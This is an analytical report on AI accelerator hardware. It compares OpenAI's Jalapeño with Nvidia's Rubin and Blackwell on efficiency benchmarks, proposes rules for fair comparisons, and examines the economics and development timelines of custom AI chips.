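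In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured how many correct answers a chip gives per joule when it handles one request at a time. Compared with Apple's M4 Max, a chip for personal computers, SambaNova's SN40L gave 6.5 to 7.4 times as many and Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU, gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many. This makes the SN40L roughly three to five times as efficient as the B200. The result agrees with Golden and colleagues' finding that dedicated chips do best at small batch sizes, although the B200 is a much newer GPU than the H100.

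### Jalapeño's design

When OpenAI unveiled its dedicated accelerator, Jalapeño, in June 2026, it promised performance per watt "substantially better than current state-of-the-art" but gave no figures. In August it invited the research firm SemiAnalysis to its lab, and Shan and colleagues published the results.

Jalapeño has a single large compute die and HBM4 that delivers 15.4 terabytes per second. Like the TPU, it multiplies matrices in systolic arrays, but its arrays can also work on smaller blocks, so fewer cells sit empty when a layer's dimensions don't divide evenly into full blocks.

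The designers focused on removing fixed delays. Each slice of cores has a short path to its own part of the HBM, and a separate network combines results from different slices. On a GPU, requests travel through a more complicated memory system, and programmers have to hide the delay by giving each core plenty of work, which is easy with large batches but hard with small ones.

Jalapeño's cores also have caches and can execute instructions out of order, whereas most other accelerators rely on software to schedule every transfer. The chip depends on prefetching, or loading data before the program needs it. Prefetching can avoid a lot of waiting, but it makes a kernel's speed harder to predict.

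OpenAI uses the same chips for prefill and decode, so it can adjust to changes in demand during the day. Shan and colleagues think separate pools can still be better where demand is large and predictable.

### Peak arithmetic and memory per watt

Jalapeño's peak arithmetic isn't unusually efficient. Shan and colleagues give it 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second at a TDP of 700 watts. Each of the two compute dies in a Rubin GPU has a peak of 17.5 quadrillion at 900 to 1,150 watts, depending on the configuration. In trillions of operations per second per watt, that is

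$$\text{Jalapeño: } \frac{13{,}400}{700} = 19.1 \qquad \text{Rubin: } \frac{17{,}500}{900} = 19.4 \;\text{ to }\; \frac{17{,}500}{1{,}150} = 15.2$$

Jalapeño's advantage is therefore between 0% and 26%. The 13.4 quadrillion figure is also for the B0 stepping, which was still in the factory in August. The benchmarks ran on the earlier A0 stepping, and B0 should do about 25% more work per watt than A0.

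The difference in memory bandwidth per watt is much larger. Jalapeño gets 22 gigabytes per second for each watt of TDP. A complete Rubin GPU has 19.2 terabytes per second at 1,800 to 2,300 watts, or 8 to 11 gigabytes per second per watt. Jalapeño therefore has 2.1 to 2.6 times as much bandwidth per watt, and bandwidth usually limits decode. OpenAI seems to have gained more by choosing a different balance of memory and arithmetic than by making the arithmetic more efficient.

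### Kernels written by Codex

A new chip has no library of tuned kernels, and Jalapeño's reliance on prefetching makes good ones harder to write. OpenAI gave much of the kernel writing to Codex, its coding agent. The kernels, some about 3,000 lines long, are in Gluon, a language that OpenAI built on Triton and that gives programmers detailed control of the hardware. Engineers supervised Codex closely at first, but a more powerful internal version later took over more of the work.

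DeepSeek's models were a good test because they use a compressed form of attention for which OpenAI had no kernels of its own until it prepared for the benchmark. According to Shan and colleagues, Codex wrote working, efficient kernels without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. In less than two weeks, throughput more than doubled at some levels of interactivity. In eight days, the team also went from dividing a model among 8 chips to 32.

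Shan and colleagues checked that the kernels were correct by confirming that the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were about as good as when they ran on Nvidia's chips. This check would catch a badly broken kernel but might miss small errors.

This is stronger evidence for AI-written kernels than the tests on Nvidia's A100, where experts had already done most of the work. But OpenAI is an unusual case because it designed the chip, the language and the coding agent. TechInsights, which analyses semiconductors, still considers the software's maturity a weak point, while Shan and colleagues consider the software already proven.

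### Jalapeño's results

With a single user, Jalapeño produced more than 700 tokens per second on DeepSeek R1, nearly 700 on Kimi K2.5 and about 1,400 on GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight model. Its lead was also large when it served more users. On Kimi K2.5, at 100 tokens per second per user, it had more than nine times the output of the next best chip. On GPT-OSS, its throughput per megawatt was nearly double the highest result at any speed from GB200, Nvidia's first 72-GPU Blackwell system.

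However, Blackwell is a generation older and uses slower memory, so Shan and colleagues also compared Jalapeño with the Rubin results published in July. Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt, at about the same cost per token.

Several of the test conditions favoured Jalapeño. OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and Shan and colleagues watched the runs in person but didn't run their full set of benchmarks. Each request had a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000, with no further turns. A coding agent repeatedly returns to the same long context, which puts far more strain on the software that stores and moves caches. The models were also not the largest or newest available. The Jalapeño chips were engineering samples in a lab, whereas customers were starting to receive Rubin.

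Jalapeño was at a strong disadvantage in one respect, because the rival chips used speculative decoding and it didn't. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Shan and colleagues say that the technique makes tokens three to five times cheaper, and they expect Jalapeño to improve further when OpenAI adds it.

A gain of that size is unlikely with large batches. Speculative decoding uses arithmetic circuits that would otherwise be idle while data loads from memory, and Jalapeño has fewer of these to spare than Rubin. With 4-bit weights and no cache, arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch size of about 218 on Jalapeño, compared with 456 on Rubin. If the main model checks four tokens per user at once, the limits fall to about 54 users on Jalapeño and 114 on Rubin. Beyond those limits, checking wrong guesses uses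 arithmetic capacity that is needed for other users.

Jalapeño has probably matched Rubin on short requests, and may be well ahead of it. The tests can't show how it would do with long agent sessions on the largest models.

### Rubin against Blackwell

Rubin's results depend heavily on the baseline. The cloud company CoreWeave published the first measurements in July and reported that a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200 on DeepSeek R1 when both systems gave each user about 150 tokens per second.

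Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, point out that the GB200 figures were from 2025, when its software was much less mature. They compared Rubin with GB300, the improved version of Blackwell, using that system's results from July 2026:

| Tokens per second per user | Rubin's lead over GB200 (2025 results) | Rubin's lead over GB300 (July 2026 results) |
|---|---|---|
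| Low speeds | under 3 times | about 2 times |
| 150 | about 10 times | between 2 and 4 times |
| 200 | about 6 times | about 4 times |
| 300 | GB200 can't reach this speed | 5.4 times |

The 5.4 in the last row is also misleading, because GB300 can barely run at 300 tokens per second per user. Its throughput drops sharply at that speed, so any system that can easily sustain it will look far better. Rubin produced 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt at that speed, or about 10 joules per token. At 350 tokens per second per user, which neither Blackwell system could reach, Rubin needed about 14 joules per token.

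CoreWeave used an engineering sample of the rack, and Ibarra and colleagues didn't independently verify the results. They think testing with DeepSeek R1 limited Rubin's performance, because Rubin's larger and faster memory should help most with bigger models.

Rubin's lead in training is smaller. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry body MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a given accuracy. NVIDIA (2026) reports that 1,024 Rubin GPUs trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes in the November round, while the same number of GPUs in GB300 systems took 8.03 minutes. Rubin was therefore 1.9 times as fast on this test, and it was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast per GPU on the other six. These figures are not adjusted for power use.

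On the same day, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported that throughput per watt for AI agents had risen more than tenfold on a newer MLPerf benchmark. Nvidia could fairly describe the same chip as either 1.5 or 10 times better than the last one. The difference is probably due mostly to the workloads, since training depends mainly on arithmetic, while fast responses depend more on memory and links.

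The MLPerf results also weaken a conclusion that Shan and colleagues drew in August. Nvidia hadn't let them benchmark Rubin, which they took as a sign that its software was immature. But Rubin appeared in MLPerf's inference benchmark in September (Schilling, 2026, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*), and by November it had completed all seven training tests.

Few dedicated accelerators take part in MLPerf, the obvious place to compare them with GPUs. Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* notes that Google submitted no TPU in either the September 2025 or the April 2026 inference round, but Google (2026) published ten results in November's training round, divided between its Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Chipmakers that submit regularly often choose different models and system sizes, so their results are only partly comparable, according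 to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026).

### Rules for a fair comparison

Five rules would remove most of the distortion from published comparisons.

1. Compare chips of the same generation. Rubin and Jalapeño are a fair pair, because their designs went to the factory within about a month of each other. The CS-3 and the H100 are not, since Cerebras announced the CS-3 two years after the H100 came out.

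2. Use the same number format, or show that the answers are equally accurate. This rule alone can change the winner. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) gave the first independent inference results for Ironwood, with FP8 on both sides, and Ironwood delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Blackwell GPUs. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, then tested longer agent sessions. On the GLM-5.2 model, Ironwood again won when every chip used FP8, but Nvidia's GPUs won when they used 4-bit numbers, at some cost in accuracy. If a model works equally well in 4 bits, then the ability to use them is a real advantage of the GPU, and forcing it to use FP8 would be unfair.

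3. Compare batch sizes that give users the same speed, and do so at several speeds. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that data-centre chips gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers per joule with a batch size of 64 as with a batch size of 1. That is a bigger difference than they found between any two of the chips discussed above. A table with one number per chip can therefore favour almost any of them.

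4. Allow for the age of the software. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page reports that software alone raised GB300's throughput by up to 2.7 times between one inference round and the next. Someone buying chips today should compare results from the same month. Someone forecasting how good a new chip will eventually be should compare it with the older chip's results at the same age, as CoreWeave did with GB200, and should say so clearly.

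5. Count the power of the whole system. A Jalapeño rack has 128 chips with a combined TDP of 90 kilowatts, but the rack itself draws 130, and the host computers beside it draw another 31. That comes to about 1,260 watts per chip, 1.8 times the TDP, before cooling. Systems with separate chips for prefill and decode raise a further problem. SemiAnalysis normally divides output by the power of the decode GPUs alone, while CoreWeave included the prefill GPUs, so Ibarra and colleagues had to convert their own data before they could compare the two. Power readings from a chip's own software can also be off by 10 to 15%, which is enough to reverse a narrow win.

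## What a dedicated chip costs and when it pays

A dedicated chip can win a fair comparison of speed and energy use and still lose its owner money, because the owner pays for the design before the first chip arrives and recovers that money only by installing enough chips. Chip prices are also hard to compare, because some include a much larger profit margin than others.

### Break-even volume

The number of chips a firm needs is the fixed cost of the design divided by the saving on each chip. If the firm would otherwise buy GPUs, then

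$$N = \frac{F}{rG - C}$$

where $F$ is the design cost, $G$ is the price of a GPU, $C$ is the price of each custom chip, and $r$ is the share of one GPU's work that a custom chip can do.

Estimates of $F$ vary about tenfold. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that industry sources had told Reuters an advanced AI chip costs roughly $500 million to develop. Arm, which licenses processor designs, estimates $500 million to $700 million for a design on a 2-nanometre process. The consultancy IBS estimates $725 million, including $314 million for software, according to *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* in Tom's Hardware.

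These figures may be too high. IBS's estimate for a 14- or 16-nanometre chip fell from about $310 million in 2014 to $106 million in 2018, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* A similar correction would lower IBS's figure for a 5-nanometre chip from $542 million to about $280 million. SemiAnalysis has worked with start-ups that created 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software.

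Google's Ironwood is a convenient example for the other inputs. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays about $12,000 for each one and that a GPU in Nvidia's GB200 system costs $33,000 to $42,000, or about $37,000 in the middle of the range. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, put Ironwood's peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth about 10% below the GB200's, so $r$ is 0.9. With a design cost of $500 million:

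$$N = \frac{500{,}000{,}000}{0.9 \times 37{,}000 - 12{,}000} \approx 23{,}500$$

The firm breaks even at about 13,000 chips with the $280 million estimate and 34,000 with the $725 million one. The chip's performance affects this number more. If weak software limits the chip to 45% of a GPU's work, the saving per chip drops from $21,300 to $4,650 and the firm needs 108,000 chips to break even.

The formula also applies only if the project succeeds. Tesla closed its Dojo programme after years of work, and Microsoft's first Maia chip never ran production AI services at scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). If half of such projects fail, each successful chip has to recover the design costs of two, which doubles the break-even volume.

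### The cost of arriving late

A late chip has to compete with a better GPU. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. If GPUs improve at that rate while the custom chip is delayed, the Ironwood example changes quickly:

| Delay | Cost of the same work on a new GPU | Saving per chip | Break-even volume | Net gain on 400,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
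| None | $33,300 | $21,300 | 23,500 | $8.0 billion |
| 1 year | $22,300 | $10,300 | 48,000 | $3.6 billion |
| 2 years | $15,000 | $3,000 | 167,000 | $0.7 billion |
| 3 years | $10,100 | none | never | a loss |

For a buyer of 400,000 chips, the first year of delay costs $4.4 billion, almost nine times the design budget, so the buyer should be willing to spend a lot more on design if that saves a few months. If a chip does only 45% of a GPU's work, a one-year delay eliminates its cost advantage, because a new GPU would then do the same work for $11,200, less than the chip's own price.

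GPU performance per dollar improves in jumps. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. How much a delay to a dedicated chip matters therefore depends mostly on whether a new GPU generation comes out in the meantime.

This happened to Google's TPU v6e. It nearly matched the H100's peak arithmetic but arrived two years later. At Epoch's price of about $4,100, each chip still saved Google roughly $22,000 compared with an H100. But GB200 was reaching buyers at about the same time, and the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic on a GB200 cost only about $13,600. Compared with the GB200, each v6e saved $9,500, which raised the break-even volume from 23,000 chips to 53,000. Google uses enough TPUs that the chip was worthwhile either way, but a smaller firm could have lost money on it.

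### How much of the price gap is profit

Epoch's figures for the last quarter of 2025 seem to show that custom chips are far better value than GPUs. The third column of this table gives peak performance per dollar, with the H100 at its 2025 price as 1.0. The last two columns correct for the chip suppliers' gross margins, the share of a price left after production costs:

| Chip | Share of spending | Performance per dollar, at the price Epoch uses | Assumed gross margin | Performance per dollar, at production cost |
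|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1% | 1.0 | 75% | 4.0 |
| GB200 | 26% | 1.8 | 75% | 7.0 |
| GB300 | 53% | 2.3 | 75% | 9.3 |
| Trainium2 | 2% | 4.4 | unknown, probably small | 4.4 or somewhat more |
| TPU v6e | 3% | 5.9 | 60% | 14.7 |

Epoch AI uses the sale price for Nvidia's chips, since that is what their owners pay. For Google's and Amazon's chips, it uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which excludes any margin they would add for an outside buyer. It plans to adjust its prices for Google's TPUs as Google's direct sales to other firms grow.

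The 75% margin for Nvidia comes from Patel and colleagues, who describe it as a fourfold markup. The 60% is Epoch's estimate for Broadcom, which does the physical design of TPUs and manages their production. At the prices paid, TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as GB300. At production cost, its lead is

$$2.5 \times \frac{1-0.75}{1-0.60} \approx 1.6$$

Nvidia's margin on the chips themselves may be higher than 75%. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates it at about 80% for the B200. A margin that high would reduce TPU v6e's lead over GB300 to a factor of about 1.3, so margins account for a factor of 1.6 to 2 in the 2.5-fold gap. They account for more than the whole gap between Trainium2 and GB300, since GB300 probably costs less to produce per unit of performance.

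Part of the remaining difference comes from using less memory, not from better engineering. TPU v6e has two stacks of HBM and the H100 has five, and HBM makes up nearly half of the B200's production cost. Specialisation changes the processor silicon most, and the B200's costs about $900. A design that did the same arithmetic with half that silicon would therefore save only about 7% of the production cost.

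The choice of number format favours Nvidia. Epoch multiplies each chip's peak rate by the number of bits in the format, and GB300's score of 2.3 apparently uses its 4-bit rate. At 8 bits, which TPU v6e also supports, GB300 would score about 1.5, and the TPU's lead would be larger.

Ironwood is also sold to outside companies, so its sale price can be compared with that of the GB200. Patel and colleagues estimate that the 400,000 Ironwoods Anthropic is buying are worth about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 per chip. GB200 racks cost $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. At these prices, Ironwood offers 1.6 to 1.8 times as much peak performance per dollar as the GB200. The figure is 2.8 times if Google's procurement price for the bare chip is used instead.

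Measured speeds also suggest that price is the main advantage. Ironwood's 50% lead per dollar in the SemiAnalysis tests came at 20 tokens per second per user, where it produced only 5% more tokens than a B200. The lead was 77% at Google's internal cost instead of an outside buyer's. But GB300 was about 30% ahead per dollar at medium response times when it used separate chips for prefill and decode, which Google's software for outside customers didn't yet fully support.

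### The limit on gains from cheaper chips

Competition could force Nvidia to lower its margin, but a price cut is a one-off gain, and the rest of the data centre limits its size. If a gigawatt of capacity costs $T$, Nvidia's share of that is $V$ and Nvidia cuts its prices by a fraction $x$, then a dollar buys

$$\frac{T}{T-xV}$$

times as much computing power. Suppose a gigawatt costs $50 billion and $22 billion of that goes to Nvidia. Halving Nvidia's prices, which would lower its gross margin from 75% to 50%, gives $50/39$, or about 1.3 times as much.

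The $50 billion figure is reasonable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's racks, estimates $47 billion for Vera Rubin (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). Nvidia's figure is $50 billion to $60 billion. The brokerage Bernstein gives a much lower estimate of $35 billion in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

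The $22 billion is harder to confirm. It is 44% of the total, while Bernstein attributes 39% to GPUs, 3% to CPUs and 13% to networking. Nvidia sells all three, but only some of the networking, so its share should be between 39% and 55%. If we use Bernstein's total and count only GPUs, halving the price gives a factor of 1.24, so the result doesn't depend much on whose figures are right.

Bernstein also calculates that lowering the margin from about 70% to 50% would pay for nearly 19% more racks. (The article also calls this a 19% saving in capital cost, but the saving is about 16%. Spending the saved money on more racks gives the 19%.)

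Chips wear out faster than buildings, so they make up a larger part of the yearly cost than of the construction cost. Epoch AI counts 24% of the price of servers and 13% of the price of facilities as a cost each year. Using those rates and adding the cost of electricity raises the factor only from 1.28 to 1.32. Even if Nvidia sold everything at production cost, the construction budget would buy only about 1.5 times as much computing power.

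Patel and colleagues estimate that an Ironwood costs Google 44% less to own and run than a GB200, which gives it about 1.6 times as much peak performance per dollar. With the inputs above, a cut in Nvidia's margin could not account for a gain that large, so Google may also be saving on other equipment, or Nvidia's share of the cost may be higher than the 44% used above. An outside customer also pays Google's margin, so their cost is up to 30% lower than for a GB200, which brings the factor back to 1.3.

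### Why the largest buyers design chips

A break-even volume of 23,500 chips corresponds to about $800 million of GPU purchases, and all the work those GPUs would have done has to suit the new chip. If the chip is two years late, the figure rises to $2.5 billion. The firm then has to pay for another design when the next GPU comes out. A start-up has to sell even more chips to break even, because it must offer customers part of the saving to persuade them to switch. If it gives away half the saving, its break-even volume doubles.

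Few firms have enough demand to justify a dedicated chip. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone holds about a quarter, equal to around 5 million H100s, Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs provide almost 4 million of those H100-equivalents (uncertainty range 3.1 to 4.5 million). Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that TPUs make up around three quarters of Google's computing power and that the other four firms rely mainly on Nvidia.

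Amazon is also far above break-even. It had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by February 2026. Each costs about $4,000 and has 66% of an H100's peak arithmetic. The same peak arithmetic on GB200s would cost roughly $5,700 more. At that saving, 88,000 chips would recover a $500 million design cost, and Amazon has about 16 times that many.

Custom chips are gaining share but remain a minority. Tom's Hardware reported in May that they were expected to be in 27.8% of AI servers shipped in 2026. Their shipments were expected to grow by 44.6%, compared with 16.1% for merchant GPUs, which implies a share of about 24% in 2025. Their share of spending is smaller because each chip costs less. In Epoch's data for late 2025, Trainium2 and TPU v6e together accounted for 5% of spending and 11% of the performance bought.

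### Bargaining power and supply

A custom chip can pay for itself without replacing many GPUs if it leads Nvidia to offer better terms. For a firm that spends $10 billion a year on GPUs, a 5% discount saves $500 million in one year, which is the whole cost of designing a chip. Nvidia has to believe that the firm would otherwise buy fewer of its GPUs, though, and the firm may be able to convince it of that without having its own chip.

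Patel and colleagues calculate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet before installing any TPUs, because it had the option of buying them. That estimate is probably too high. They explain that Nvidia prefers investing in AI companies to cutting its prices, and they seem to count the investment as a discount. But OpenAI gave up shares in return for that money.

A firm may also design its own chip to secure its supply. When Nvidia can't deliver enough GPUs, the alternative to a custom chip may be no chip at all. A custom chip that is no cheaper than a GPU can then still be worth designing, if the firm earns more from the extra computing power than the chip costs. Anthropic is building a chip design team but plans to keep using hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to The Standard's *Anthropic to build in house chip design team for Claude hire engineers*.

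Companies that design new chips still depend on existing factories. Axios' *The AI chip rush is crowding the same narrow pipeline* (2026) describes how hard it is for designers to secure manufacturing, memory and packaging. TSMC makes the custom chips for all the big cloud companies, and Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's advanced packaging is now scarcer than its wafer production. Nvidia has reserved about 60% of that packaging capacity. Broadcom has about 15%, which it must divide among Google, OpenAI, Meta and its other customers.

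Google has more control over its supply than firms that depend on Nvidia, but Patel and colleagues found in late 2025 that it still couldn't install TPUs as fast as it wanted. It was mainly short of electric power, and Google could take up to three years to sign a contract with a new data-centre supplier.

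## From design decision to working chip

A year's delay can cost the buyer of a custom chip several times the design budget, so firms try hard to shorten the time from decision to working chip. Most published figures cover only part of that time. OpenAI's nine-month figure for Jalapeño, for example, covers a period that ends before the factory has made any chips.

### The stages in order

Firms rarely publish how long each stage takes. The durations below are rough figures for a large AI chip on a recent manufacturing process. Several stages overlap, so the figures don't add up to the total.

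| Stage | Input | Output | Rough duration | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team and architecture | A budget and a forecast of future workloads | A specification of cores, memory, links and power | 6–12 months | The forecast is wrong, or experienced engineers are hard to hire |
| Logic design | The specification | Code that describes every circuit | 6–12 months | The specification changes late |
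| Verification | The code and the specification | Evidence that the two agree | Runs alongside logic design and layout | A bug slips through |
| Physical layout | The code | The position of every transistor and wire | 6–9 months | Signals arrive too late, or the design doesn't fit |
| Tape-out | The finished layout | A set of masks for the factory | A few weeks | A last-minute error postpones it |
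| Fabrication | Masks and blank wafers | Processor dies | 3–4 months | Too many dies have defects |
| Packaging | Dies and HBM | Complete modules | 1–2 months | Modules warp or connections fail |
| Bring-up | The first modules and their software | Working samples and a list of faults | 2–4 months | Faults appear that simulation missed |
| Revised stepping | The list of faults | Corrected chips | 3–9 months | The correction causes a new fault |
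| Release to production | The final stepping | Chips fit to ship in volume | 2–6 months | Chips fail after long use or at high temperature |

Logic designers write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes what each circuit does in every clock cycle. For example, the code for one cell of a systolic array specifies the multiplication and addition that the cell does in each cycle.

Verification is usually the longest job. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), an essay on what AI does in chip design, reports that it often takes more than half the schedule. Engineers can't test every case. A computer can test all of the about 4 billion possible combinations of two BF16 numbers, but testing the $2^{64}$ combinations of two FP32 numbers would take 585 years at a billion tests per second. Engineers therefore run huge numbers of random tests, prove some properties mathematically and try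 real software on a slow replica of the chip.

During layout, engineers have to make sure every signal can reach its destination within one clock cycle, which is about 1.4 nanoseconds on TPU v2. If a path is too slow, they move a block or rewrite its logic, which may slow another path. They repeat this until every path is fast enough, a process called timing closure.

After tape-out, the factory makes masks, each carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip. A common rule of thumb is 1 to 1.5 days of factory time per mask layer, so a chip with 80 layers takes about three to four months, and adding engineers doesn't shorten that.

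Large dies are also likely to have defects. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* estimates from a photograph that Jalapeño's compute die measures about 840 square millimetres, close to the largest area that the factory's machines can print at once. If a wafer has an average of one random defect per 10 square centimetres, the share of such dies without any defect is

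$$e^{-0.1 \times 8.4} \approx 43\%$$

Designers therefore include spare circuitry. Ironwood's matrix units have a redundant row, and Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI can use Jalapeño dies with some faulty cores or channels.

Bring-up starts when the first packaged chips reach the lab. Engineers check power, clocks and memory before they try whole models. A chip that runs everything correctly still isn't ready for sale until the firm has tested how long it lasts. One standard test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Some chips pass the factory's tests but occasionally get a calculation wrong without warning. Jouppi and colleagues describe a self-test circuit inside Ironwood's matrix units that looks for such chips during manufacturing and again in the data centre.

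### Which stages overlap

Verification starts as soon as the first blocks of logic exist and continues after tape-out. If engineers find a bug while the factory is making the first chips, they can plan to fix it in the next stepping. Layout also starts before the logic is finished, because a trial layout shows which parts will be too large or too slow.

Software development doesn't have to wait for the chip either. According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI has a simulator of Jalapeño that predicts measured speed to within 5%, so programmers can test a kernel's performance without running it on hardware. But a given chip has to be fabricated before it can be packaged.

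Generations overlap too. Google was well into developing TPU v2 when it announced the first TPU in May 2016, and v2 went into service 12 months later. A firm that needs 30 months per chip and wants a new one every year must have two or three designs in progress at any time. The interval between two generations is therefore a poor guide to how long either one took to develop.

### Revised steppings and Blackwell's mask change

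Chipmakers usually change the letter of a stepping, or chip revision, when they revise the transistors (A0 to B0), and only the number when they revise just the wiring above them (A0 to A1). A wiring change is faster because the factory makes the wiring last and can apply the change to partly finished wafers. A transistor change requires starting new wafers.

A flaw found late delayed the production ramp of Nvidia's Blackwell GPU by about three months. In May 2024, Jensen Huang told investors that production would ramp up in Nvidia's third fiscal quarter, which began at the end of July. In August, the company said that it had changed one of the GPU's masks to improve the yield (the share of usable chips) and that the ramp would begin in the fourth quarter instead. Huang later said that the chips worked but the yield was low, and that Nvidia was entirely to blame.

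A three-month delay is fairly mild. Nvidia said the chip needed no functional changes. A logic bug that required changes to the transistors would have meant another full pass through fabrication and packaging, then more testing.

A new stepping can bring improvements even when nothing was broken. Jalapeño's B0 is more efficient than A0 and has much better tracing, which records what the chip is doing and helps engineers find out why a program is slow.

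### Published totals

Published estimates of the normal time seem inconsistent because they have different start and end points. Jouppi and colleagues give two to three years from design to deployment. *Defying Moore*, a *Communications of the ACM* article that argues for specialised chips on older manufacturing processes, gives about 18 months, but only from logic design to bring-up. Tom's Hardware gives 1.5 to 2 years to design a custom chip from scratch. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum Group, describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for a leading accelerator.

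These figures are roughly consistent. If fabrication and packaging take six months, an 18-month path from logic design to bring-up leaves 12 months for logic, verification and layout. Assembling the team and designing the architecture take another 6 to 12 months beforehand, so tape-out comes 18 to 24 months after the project starts. The first chips arrive six months later, at 24 to 30 months, and testing and installation bring the total close to Google's upper figure of three years.

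The 18-month figure may be a little optimistic. *Defying Moore* uses it to argue that a new chip is a manageable project for many kinds of organisation, and the timeline doesn't include hiring a team or deploying the chip.

### Jalapeño's many durations

Jalapeño has at least three possible starting dates:

- April 2024. Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025 that, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI had been working with Broadcom for 18 months.
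- July 2024. Hiring began about then, going by Shan and colleagues' 16 months to the tape-out in November 2025.
- February 2025. Initial design began about then, going by the nine months that OpenAI gives, if those end at the same tape-out.

OpenAI was still building its chip team in October 2024. It had about 20 chip engineers, including some who had worked on Google's TPUs, and hoped to have its first chip by 2026, according to Fortune (2024).

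The finishing date makes even more difference. This table gives the number of months from each start to each finish, using the plans of August 2026 for events that were still to come:

| Start | Tape-out, November 2025 | First benchmark results, August 2026 | First deployment, planned for December 2026 | Most of the planned output, late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work with Broadcom, April 2024 | 19 | 28 | 32 | 44 |
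| First hiring, July 2024 | 16 | 25 | 29 | 41 |
| Initial design, February 2025 | 9 | 18 | 22 | 34 |

All twelve numbers are defensible answers to how long Jalapeño took, and the largest is almost five times the smallest. OpenAI used the most impressive one in its announcement. The last column is the most useful for estimating when the chip will affect the cost of AI.

"Tape-out" is ambiguous too. Shan and colleagues give a date for the tape-out of the whole package, in which the compute die sits beside its HBM. The die's design could have gone to the factory earlier. If OpenAI's nine months end at that earlier date, the initial design also began before February 2025.

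*Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* suggests that the nine months cover only the layout, after the logic was final. That is a guess, and it fits badly with OpenAI's wording, which counts from "initial design". Nine months for layout alone would also not be worth publicizing.

The schedule after tape-out looks ordinary. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI had its first results within nine months, only three of which were spent on bring-up with actual chips. That leaves about six months for fabrication and packaging. By June 24, 2026, engineering samples were running in the lab at the clock speed and power planned for production.

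### Where Jalapeño stands now

When OpenAI announced its partnership with Broadcom in October 2025, it aimed to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported in June that the chips would start handling customers' requests later that year.

The most recent detailed account, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 25, 2026), repeats the plan to begin deployment by the end of the year but adds that production qualification was still going on. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have announced a deployment.

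Shan and colleagues expect production to grow gradually during 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year. This doesn't contradict OpenAI, because a first deployment can be tiny. They also report that OpenAI will collect reliability data with data-centre partners through January, so the first racks may partly be a test.

The next goal after the first production use is 100 megawatts. At about 1,260 watts per chip, including host computers, that would power about 80,000 chips. But 100 megawatts is only a tenth of the "gigawatt scale" in OpenAI's announcement.

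The new stepping, B0, also limits how fast OpenAI can deploy the chip. B0 was in the factory in late August. If it needs the same six months as A0, the first B0 modules could arrive as late as February 2027. Racks installed in December would then have to use A0 chips, and OpenAI has little reason to make many of those when a more efficient version is coming.

### Rubin's faster ramp

Nvidia's Rubin GPU is a good comparison because its package taped out one month before Jalapeño's. The numbers in brackets are months since each chip's tape-out.

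| Event | Rubin | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Package tape-out | October 2025 | November 2025 |
| First published results from samples | July 2026 (9) | August 2026 (9) |
| First shipments or deployment | Late August 2026 (10) | Planned for December 2026 (13) |
| Large volume | December 2026 or earlier (14) | Late 2027 (25) |

The two chips took equally long to produce their first public results, even though one of the companies had never made a chip before. But Nvidia then got far ahead in sales and deployment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reported in August that shipments were beginning, and Nvidia reached $20 billion in sales that quarter as expected. By mid-November, racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to 钛媒体's Chinese news report *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*.

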